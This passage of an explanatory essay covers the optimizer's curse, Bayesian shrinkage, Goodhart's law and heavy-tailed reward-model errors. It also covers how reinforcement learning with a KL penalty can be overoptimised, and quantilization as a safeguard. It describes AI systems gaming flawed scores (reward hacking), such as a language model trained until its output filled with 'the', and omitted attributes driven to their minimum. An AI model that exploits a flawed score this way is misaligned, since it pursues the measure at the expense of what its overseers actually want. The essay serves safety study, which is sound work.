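In the comparison above, both variances are 1 and the prior average is zero, so α is ½ and the correction halves every score. The winner of best-of-100 then has an estimate of 1.77, which equals its average true value. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the prior average.

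Shrinkage removes the curse because an option's corrected estimate is its average true value given all the scores the agent has seen. This holds for every option, so it holds for whichever one the agent picks. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by corrected estimates is never worse on average than choosing by raw scores, and is better on average if the two methods ever pick options with different corrected estimates.

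If all the options have the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage multiplies every distance from the prior average by the same factor, so the order stays the same and the agent makes the same choice with a more realistic forecast. The order can change when some scores are less reliable than others. With true values that average zero and have a variance of 1, take these two options:

- Option A scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Its estimate is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6.
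- Option B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5. Its estimate is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33.

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice. So when some scores are more reliable than others, using raw scores can lead to bad decisions as well as bad forecasts.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty programmes. True effects had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Fifteen "grounded" programmes had errors with a standard deviation of 50, and fifteen "speculative" ones had errors with a standard deviation of 200. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest raw score in 93% of runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring them and funding the top grounded programme saved nearly twice as many lives as funding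 the highest raw score. Shrinkage corrects for the errors by multiplying grounded scores by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative programme needs four times the raw score to rank equally. Choosing by the corrected scores gave the best results, because a speculative programme could still win if its score was high enough.

The same reasoning applies when one alternative has a known value. Suppose the agent already has something worth 2. On average, the best-scoring of 100 options scores 3.55 but is worth only 1.77. With these distributions, the agent should switch only for a score above 4. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) uses this idea to defend cautious managers. If a firm's present methods are better than a random innovation and its estimates are noisy, it should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better. More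 successful firms should set a higher threshold because they have more to lose.

This expected disappointment is a reason for an agent to raise its threshold, not lower it. In the example with equal variances, an agent that wants options worth at least 1 by its best estimate should set its threshold at 2.

A simpler correction would be to measure how far past choices fell short of their scores and subtract that amount from new scores. *Naive Calibration* (2022) explains why this goes wrong for an entrepreneur whose records cover only the projects she accepted. Those projects did worse than their estimates on average, so she becomes stricter. The projects that pass the stricter test have even larger errors, so they fall further short of their estimates, and she becomes stricter again.

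With the standard normal values and errors used above, an entrepreneur who can earn zero by doing nothing should accept any project that scores above 0. Repeated subtraction would raise her threshold to about 0.87, where it would settle. She would then reject 46% of the projects she should accept. Her mistake is to subtract the same amount from every score, although a project that scores 0.5 has a much smaller expected error than one that scores 3.

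### When the prior is uncertain

This assumes that the agent knows how true values and errors are distributed. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee of no disappointment fails if the prior is wrong. If the prior is too wide, the agent shrinks the scores too little and part of the curse remains. In best-of-100, an agent that believed true values had a variance of 4 instead of 1 would expect 2.84 and get 1.77. It would still choose the same option, because all the errors have the same variance.

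A wrong prior is more dangerous when error variances differ, but an agent can check how wrong its prior would have to be to change its choice. In the example with options A and B, if the true values average zero, B stays ahead unless their variance exceeds 6.5. If their variance is 1, B stays ahead unless their average exceeds about 1.57. An agent confident that its prior lies within those limits can choose B without knowing the exact figures, but it would still need a better prior to forecast what B will be worth.

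When there are many options, the agent can also estimate the prior from the scores themselves. If independent scores have a variance of 2 and their errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. *SAGE* (2026) applies this approach to a system that improves a language model's instructions in repeated cycles. Each cycle tests several changes, adopts the one with the largest measured gain, and adds that measurement to the total. The total gain came to 29.4%, which the paper describes as biased upwards by selection. The correction was substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the spread of the true effects.

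*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of shrinkage developed for experiments at Meta. The method lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments so that a mistaken shared prior does less damage. In simulations and tests on company data, it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when some of the assumptions were badly wrong.

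These methods need a good estimate of the error variance, but repeated measurements capture only the random part of the error. A delivery planner who estimated the variance by timing every route again would mistake differences in parking for differences in true value, and shrink the scores too little. Titotal raises a related difficulty with charities, where nobody observes true effectiveness directly and the spread of estimates includes both real differences and errors.

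A second, independent estimate can remove the need for a prior. The agent chooses using the first estimate and forecasts the chosen option's value using the second. If the second estimate is unbiased, the forecast is right on average because that estimate played no part in the selection. But evidence reserved for the forecast can't help the agent choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds more generally that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the chosen option's value accurately or to lose as little as possible by choosing wrongly.

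The objection is strongest where there is little record to learn from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when charities involve large and poorly understood uncertainties, and that not all uncertainty should be expressed as precise probabilities. In such cases, the result can depend heavily on the prior. For example, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies an optimizer's curse model to estimates of threats to humanity's survival. A critic replied in *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* that the model assumes from the start that high-probability threats are practically absent, and has no process for updating on evidence. If the critic is right, the model shows what follows from that prior but gives little reason to accept it.

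The charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the curse, partly because of these difficulties. It believes that its close scrutiny already reduces the problem, and it discounts some doubtful evidence case by case. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because almost all the evidence for that benefit comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. Titotal thinks that adding a full correction would count the same doubt twice, but suspects that GiveWell's approach still favours the more uncertain programmes. Working without a formal prior still involves judging how much to trust each score, and leaving the scores unadjusted amounts to trusting them completely.

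Ben-Haim's alternative avoids the prior by asking how wrong a score could be before the option fell short of what the agent needs:

robustness = (score − required value) / typical size of the error

If the agent needs a value of 1, option A has a robustness of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and option B has (2 − 1)/0.71 = 1.41, so B is safer. If it needs 1.8, A is safer, because B's score is barely above the requirement. This method satisfices on true value, and the agent needs to know only the size of the errors to use it. But without a prior, the agent can't correct for how it found the option. If 30 options are all worth zero and their scores have unit errors, the top score averages about 2. With a required value of 1, the top-scoring option then has a robustness of about 1, even though none of the 30 meets the requirement.

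## When a higher score comes with lower true value

With the normally distributed true values and errors above, a higher threshold brought more disappointment but also more true value, so the agent only had to lower its forecasts. Overoptimisation is worse because a stricter rule gives the agent less true value than a laxer one, even if searching uses no resources, so the agent has to choose differently to avoid that loss.

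### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

The law covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

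- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players who are less good than their height suggests.
- *Extremal*: selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship between score and true value no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so a link between readings and damage learned in ordinary weather fails in a storm.
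- *Causal*: acting on the score changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind there.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the score for their own ends. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and India ended up with more of them.

The first two mechanisms can affect an agent that only chooses among existing options. The other two arise only if the agent changes the world or deals with other people.

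Regressional error causes the optimizer's curse. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that this kind of error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that a definition broad enough to include it would be very broad. The objection is reasonable when the errors are normally distributed, as they are in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, because true value then keeps rising with the score. With other error distributions, noise alone can cause a loss of true value.

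### Raising the threshold without limit

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the average true value of options that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. They note in a footnote that this could model a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. An agent that accepts the first option over a threshold is in effect doing this.

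The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. To see why this matters, suppose that half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. Errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of true value. A worthless option passes a threshold t only if its error exceeds t, while a good option needs an error of only t − 1. The average true value of the accepted options is therefore

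P(error > t − 1) / [P(error > t − 1) + P(error > t)]

The table compares three kinds of error. In the power-law case, the chance that an error exceeds a positive number x is ½/(1 + x)³.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error (both sides) | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
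| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

To pass a threshold of 5, a good option needs an error above 4, while a worthless one needs an error above 5. With normal errors, this makes the good option about 110 times as likely to pass. With power-law errors, a good option is only 1.3 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a threshold of 10, because any option that scores 10 has a very large error, and an option with an error that large would nearly always have passed whether it was good or not.

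If errors in the evaluation function follow a power law, an agent does best to stop searching at a threshold of about 1, even with unlimited computation.

Kwa and colleagues prove two general theorems. The first says that the average true value of accepted options returns to its unselected average if the following conditions hold:

- The error is independent of true value, and true value has a finite average.
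- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of true value is lighter than the tail of the error by a factor that grows a little faster than the threshold itself.

The proof rests on how options reach a very high score. Few of them have a huge true value, because true value has the lighter tail. Few combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because the error is subexponential. Nearly all have an ordinary true value and a huge error. That far out, the error's tail falls so slowly that ordinary differences in true value barely change the chance of reaching such a score, so the accepted options are about as good as a random sample.

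In the second theorem, the error is again independent of true value, but its tail is light enough that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, falls to zero as t grows. If true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of accepted options also grows without limit. To see why, choose any level c. An option worth more than c + 1 can pass with at least one unit less error than an option worth less than c. As the threshold rises, this one-unit advantage becomes overwhelming, and options worth less than c disappear from those accepted. This is true for every c, however high. (In the table true value can't exceed 1, so the normal column approaches 1 instead.)

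Exponential errors fall between the cases covered by the two theorems, because one more unit of error is equally hard to get however large the error already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, true value levels off as the score rises. By their formula, it levels off at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, but at only 0.58 if the error averages 1, hardly better than the 0.50 from choosing at random.

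If true value is heavy-tailed and the error is not, a very high score usually means the option is very good. If both are heavy-tailed, whether this holds depends on which tail is heavier.

Such a loss can be hard to predict from ordinary cases. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. They gave true value a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so true value accounted for most of the usual variation in scores. With normal errors, true value rose steadily with n. With heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first but, in five of six combinations, began to fall somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws. When the error distribution was so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite, selection never raised true value by a worthwhile amount.

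El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide for errors with thick tails. If the score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 over all options, selecting fewer than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every score, since with independent normal errors stricter selection keeps helping at any correlation above zero. Still, a high overall correlation alone gives little reassurance about the options with the very highest scores.

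### Why a penalty on KL divergence may not help

One common way to limit selection is to penalise a choice rule for departing from the base distribution. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a scoring model, called a reward model, on human judgements, and then train the language model to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the base distribution is the model's output before this training. The hope is that the score is fairly accurate close to the base distribution.

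Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a rule can achieve any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The rule very rarely chooses an option with an extraordinary score and otherwise behaves as before. Suppose that scores follow the power-law distribution in the table. Choosing an option that scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.16 nats, much less than the 2.3 nats from accepting only the top tenth of options. Choosing an option that scores above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If scores are normal, raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

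A rule like this barely changes true value, because it makes the same choices as before at least 99% of the time and its rare extraordinary scores come almost entirely from error. The penalty works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed but unbounded. Kwa and colleagues show that true value then grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

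The proof for heavy tails shows that such rules exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to drive up both the score and the divergence, which could still increase true value. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a set level. In one experiment of this kind, they trained a small language model on a score with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. The text was still reasonable midway through training, but by the end it contained a very large number of "the"s and the score had passed a billion.

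Best-of-n can't exploit heavy tails with so little divergence. Its divergence is roughly ln n for large n, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed scores, the average score under best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of ln n. This bound doesn't guarantee that true value rises with the score.

### Two reward models and the independence assumption

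To test whether the errors of real scoring models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chatbot's text were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

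Because random samples rarely include the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it just 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is some evidence that neither model has a heavy tail, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The tests also measured the tail of the score, not of the error. Kwa and colleagues expect the error to be light-tailed if the score is, though exceptions are possible.

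Earlier experiments had found overoptimisation in language models, although the threshold theorems seem to imply that harder selection is safe if the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on true value, which violates an assumption of both theorems. For example, a reward model may give higher scores for some feature that people dislike, so that the outputs with the largest errors are also bad.

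Raising the threshold can lower the average true value of accepted options even when the error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of true value. In an example from the same paper, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, but for options in between it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The average true value of accepted options is 0.74 with a threshold of 1 and only 0.32 with a threshold of 4. At the higher threshold, nearly all the accepted options are mediocre ones with lucky scores, because options worth 4 or more are far rarer than errors of that size. As the threshold keeps rising, the average approaches 1, not zero as the paper states, because the best of the mediocre options need the least luck to pass. The paper's conclusion that true value does not grow without limit still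 holds.

Dependence does not always cause trouble. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider true values and errors that are jointly normal but may be correlated. When the threshold m is high, the average true value of accepted options is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. If true value varies more than the error, then a + c is positive and true value rises with the threshold, whatever the correlation.

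The result can reverse if the error varies more, even without a heavy tail. Suppose the true value has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.8. The fraction is then (1 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2), or −⅓, so each extra point of score comes with a third of a point less true value. This flaw would be easy to detect, because even among ordinary options, higher scores go with lower true value on average.

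A heavy-tailed error can do much more damage when it also depends on true value. If the error is independent, the worst result in the first theorem is that true value returns to the unselected average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly on low-value options, and raising the threshold drives true value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another in which true value falls without limit, although the error has the same average and variance at every level of true value. Only the thickness of the error's tail changes, and it is thickest for the worst options.

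A lighter tail can be worse, however. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, it makes true value fall faster, because an option must then be closer to worthless before it can receive a given large error.

### Scores that leave something out

Error and true value naturally become dependent when a score omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose score includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the machine eventually can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

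In their example, a website that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible case, assuming no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

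| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains in score also raise true value, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. Later gains lower it, and the last 0.14 points of score reduce true value by almost 1.9.

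Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes, so it would not yet have settled.

Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum need not be a disaster if that minimum is tolerable. But the paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss of true value can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the score includes and however the machine searches. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns to each attribute help to meet the first condition.

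Early in the process, improving the score can also improve true value. This holds for sufficiently small improvements if the score includes the attributes that currently add the most true value for the resources they use, and the machine doesn't waste resources. In the table, this lasts until revenue and engagement reach 5. After that, the person would need to stop the machine or change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the machine can safely keep going if it holds all the omitted attributes constant, but they acknowledge that this is hard when there are many of them and some are unknown.

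Omitting an attribute from the score leads to a loss when that attribute competes with something the score includes. The delivery planner's formula fits this pattern if saving travel time means sacrificing easy parking or a sensible order of zones, but not if the quickest route also has good parking.

### Errors on rare options and errors on common ones

A score can also cause a loss when there are only a few options and no tails to speak of. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs of a language model and two flawed scores:

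| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A is nearly accurate for the three common outputs but much too high for the two rare ones. Score B is accurate or nearly accurate for every output except the most common one, which is worthless.

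The results of best-of-n can be calculated exactly. Under score A, for example, output c wins if every draw is c or lower and at least one of them is c. With eight draws, the probability is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or about 55%. Doing this for every output gives the following averages:

| Draws | Score, using A | True value, using A | Score, using B | True value, using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
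| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under score A, true value more than doubles by eight draws, where it peaks. A few draws usually include a b or a c and seldom an e. With 100 draws, the chance of at least one e is 39%, and when there is no e, the winner is usually d, so the agent does worse than if it had taken the first output it saw. With more draws, true value approaches 0.10, the value of e. Under score B, true value falls from the start, because even two draws include the worthless output 75% of the time.

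Raising an acceptance threshold can also lower true value. An agent that accepts the first output scoring at least 0.80 on score A gets an average true value of 0.79, which is higher than best-of-n achieves with any number of draws. Raising the threshold to 0.92 excludes c, the best output, and reduces the average to 0.36.

The example also shows that KL divergence is a poor guide to harm. Best-of-8 with score A departs from the base distribution by 1.1 nats and gains a lot of true value, while best-of-2 with score B departs by only 0.17 nats and loses over 40% of it. Staying close to the base distribution doesn't protect an agent from an error in the score of an option that was already common. Five invented outputs can't show how often either pattern occurs in practice, as Wahi acknowledges.

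### Which facts about the error decide the outcome

The average size of the error is very little help in predicting how good the chosen option will be. The three error distributions in the threshold table had the same average and standard deviation, but one led to near-certain success while another brought the success rate back to chance. An error that every option shares, like the error in the oil estimate in Smith and Winkler's example, need not affect the choice, however large it is.

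There is an exact test for whether raising a threshold slightly increases true value. The change discards the options that only just pass, so true value rises if those options are worth less on average than the ones that remain, and falls if they are worth more. In Wahi's example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 fails this test because it discards c.

Since true value equals score minus error, average true value falls from one score level to the next whenever average error rises by more than the score does. If this continues at every higher score, each increase in the threshold lowers the average true value of the option the agent accepts. The error's tail determines how much of a very high score is likely to be luck. Dependence between error and true value can give the largest errors to the worst options, and the base distribution determines how soon the agent meets options with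 large errors.

An agent usually has good evidence about the error in its scores only for ordinary scores, where it has seen many options and learned how they turned out. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the shape of the upper tail of a reward model's scores and selecting more or less aggressively depending on the result. This doesn't require knowing any true values, but scores alone can't show whether the top options are very good or have scores inflated by error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines scores and outcomes together, and separates the question of whether true value eventually falls from the question of how many draws that takes. The second question may matter more to an agent with a limited budget, since a loss that begins after 1,000 draws doesn't affect an agent that makes only ten.

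## How thresholds and random choice limit the damage from errors

An agent that distrusts its highest scores can protect itself by favoring high scores less strongly. A threshold helps when many ordinary options pass it, but not when only a few do.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible outputs. Each output's score is a weighted average of its true value (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%), and the worst output has far more of that feature than the others.

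| Output | Base probability | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks informative in ordinary use because it correctly ranks the two outputs that together make up 98% of what the model produces, but the poor output gets the highest score.

Best-of-n returns the poor output if it turns up in any of the n draws, and the fair output only if every draw is fair. Its average true value is therefore

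0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

The table compares it with two thresholds:

| Rule | Average looks | Chance of the poor output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first output | 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| Best of 20 | 20 | 33% | 0.734 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 87% | 0.466 |
| First scoring at least 0.60 | 2 | 4% | 0.880 |
| First scoring at least 0.63 | 50 | 100% | 0.400 |

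Best-of-n does best with four draws, and from 19 draws onward it does worse than taking the first output. The threshold of 0.60 does better than best-of-n at every n and needs only about two draws. When the good and poor outputs are both drawn, best-of-n always chooses the poor one. The threshold rule takes whichever comes first, which is usually the good one because it is more than 24 times as common.

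Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.63 removes this advantage, because only the poor output still passes. An agent that didn't know the true values would have no obvious reason to prefer the lower threshold.

Gans studies training with a penalty on KL divergence. The best rule under such a penalty multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gans shows that the average true value of the rule's outputs falls to 0.4 as β approaches zero. Even the best β, about 0.035, gives only 0.862, because the rule still favours the poor output over the good one.

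### Accepting the first good option is quantilizing

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of options, using the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth and ignores differences in score within that group. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor proposing this rule for AI systems whose goals leave out some of what their operators care about. In the announcement, MIRI described quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing.

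The two rules are in fact the same if a satisficer draws options independently from the base distribution and accepts the first one that passes. Let B(x) be the base probability of option x, and let q be the total base probability of all the options that pass the threshold. The agent takes an acceptable option x on its first look with probability B(x). It takes x on its second look with probability (1 − q)B(x), because the first draw must have failed, and on its third with probability (1 − q)²B(x). Adding these up gives

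B(x) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = B(x)/q

A quantilizer chooses x with this probability. Conversely, any quantilizer can work by setting a threshold that a fraction q of options pass. If many options tie at the threshold, it randomly accepts just enough of them to make the fraction exactly q.

A quantilizer's designer chooses q, which determines the threshold, whereas Simon's satisficer chooses the threshold, and q then depends on how common good scores are. A satisficer that doesn't know q can estimate it from the length of its searches, since it examines 1/q options on average before accepting one. In the example above, a threshold of 0.63 leads to an average search of 50 options, which the agent should treat as a warning that it is accepting only about 2% of the options it examines.

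Random choice can be useful even when an agent has time to examine every option. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that may receive false reward readings in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. It doesn't simply go to the state with the highest reading because that reading may be false. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward gets close to zero when only a small fraction of states give false readings.

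Choosing at random among the acceptable options prevents a single bad option from being the result every time. The paper compares this to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a method that is fast on lists in random order but can be slow on others. A programmer who can't rely on getting a random list can shuffle it first, so that no particular list is reliably slow.

### How much harm can get through

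Let h(x) be the harm that option x does, measured in any unit and never negative. A quantilizer gives no option more than 1/q times its base probability, so

average harm = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ Σ [B(x)/q] h(x) = (1/q) × average harm of the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the agent does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as it would by ignoring the score, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. The bound holds whichever options are harmful, so the agent doesn't need to identify them. *Embedded Agency* points out that this makes it possible to rely on a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

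Best-of-n has a similar bound. It can choose x only if x appears in at least one of n draws, and the probability of that is at most nB(x). Its average harm is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 have the same bound and evaluate about the same number of options.

To compare the actual risks, suppose that one option in 1,000 is harmful and that the harmful options have the highest scores of all:

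| Average looks | Chance of harm with a threshold | Chance of harm with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

With q = 0.1, an agent faces a 1% chance of harm, compared with 63% for an agent that takes the best of 1,000. But most of the difference comes from how selective each agent is. A satisficer with a threshold that only one option in 1,000 passes would choose a harmful option every time, which is worse than best-of-1,000. A threshold protects an agent only if it keeps q large. A rule such as accepting anything within 1% of the highest possible score may therefore fail to protect the agent, because nearly every option that scores so well could be harmful.

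These figures are also the worst case. If harmful options passed the threshold no more often than others, the chance of harm would stay at 0.1% no matter how small q was.

A limit on the probability of each option is stronger than a limit on KL divergence. With the power-law scores described earlier, a rule could choose an option that scores above 1,000 once in every 100 decisions and still keep its KL divergence low. Only about one option in two billion scores that high, so the rule makes such options roughly 20 million times as likely as a random draw would. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make them at most 10 times as likely, so it would choose one at most once in 200 million decisions.

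### Why no other rule does better under the same limit

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best rule with this protection. Suppose a decision-maker wants average harm to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whichever options are harmful. Then no option can have more than 1/q times its base probability, because all the harm might come from that option. Within this limit, the decision-maker gets the highest average score by starting with the top-scoring option and giving each option as much probability as allowed until the probabilities add up to 1. The included options then make up the top fraction q of the base distribution, so the rule is a quantilizer.

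Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* explains why subtracting a penalty from the score of each unusual option, then taking the highest-scoring option, fails as an alternative to random choice. An agent that does this tends to settle on one option and choose it every time. If the base distribution proposes that option once in a million draws, the agent makes it a million times as likely, and the expected harm from it that the score omits rises by the same factor.

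The theorem doesn't say how large q should be. Suppose that the score may overstate an option's true value but never understates it, and let k be the average overstatement under the base distribution. Treating the overstatement as the harm gives

average true value ≥ average score of the chosen options − k/q

The table shows this guarantee when scores are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01:

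| q | Average score | Largest average overstatement (k/q) | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Each tenfold reduction in q makes the possible loss 10 times as large but adds less to the score than the one before. The best guarantee in this case comes from a q of about 0.03. If k were larger, the agent should be less selective, and if all options had the same score, it would gain nothing by selecting. Carey notes in the post that when k is above zero, making q ever smaller is the best policy only in the unrealistic case where scores rise fast enough to keep up with 1/q.

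### When copying or maximising has a better guarantee

The guarantee above depends on the score never understating an option's true value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case without this assumption. In Carey's setting, the base distribution consists of human demonstrations of a task. The score may overrate what the demonstrators do, but by no more than k on average. The goal is to find a rule for the agent that maximizes average true value under the worst errors this limit allows.

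| Possible errors in individual scores | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any overstatement, limited understatement | Quantilizing |
| Limited overstatement, any understatement | Maximising the score or copying the demonstrations |
| Any overstatement or understatement | Copying the demonstrations |

In the first case, if the score can understate true value by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c when q = 0.1. This is because the average error in the demonstrations may be low only because understatements cancel out large overstatements. A quantilizer may then keep the overrated actions and discard the underrated ones.

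A threshold could make the delivery planner's choices less safe. Suppose that experienced drivers propose routes, and the planner picks at random from the fastest 10% of them. Some of the slower routes may be slow because they avoid a dangerous junction, a benefit that the formula omits, and the planner would discard them. Taking any route that the drivers proposed might have been safer.

MIRI's announcement mentions a more extreme version, in which ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of good not counted in the score, and the other half do 100 units of harm. Picking an ordinary action at random then does no harm on average, but the top tenth by score might all be harmful.

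In the second case, the score overstates true value by at most c, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring option is guaranteed at least that score minus c. A quantilizer with q below 1 never chooses some of the low-scoring options. In the worst case, the score overstates the value of every option it does choose by c, while large understatements among the discarded options keep the average error of the demonstrations low. The quantilizer is then guaranteed only its average score minus c, which is less than the maximiser's guarantee. Copying is better than maximising if k is small enough compared with c, and worse if the highest score is far above the average.

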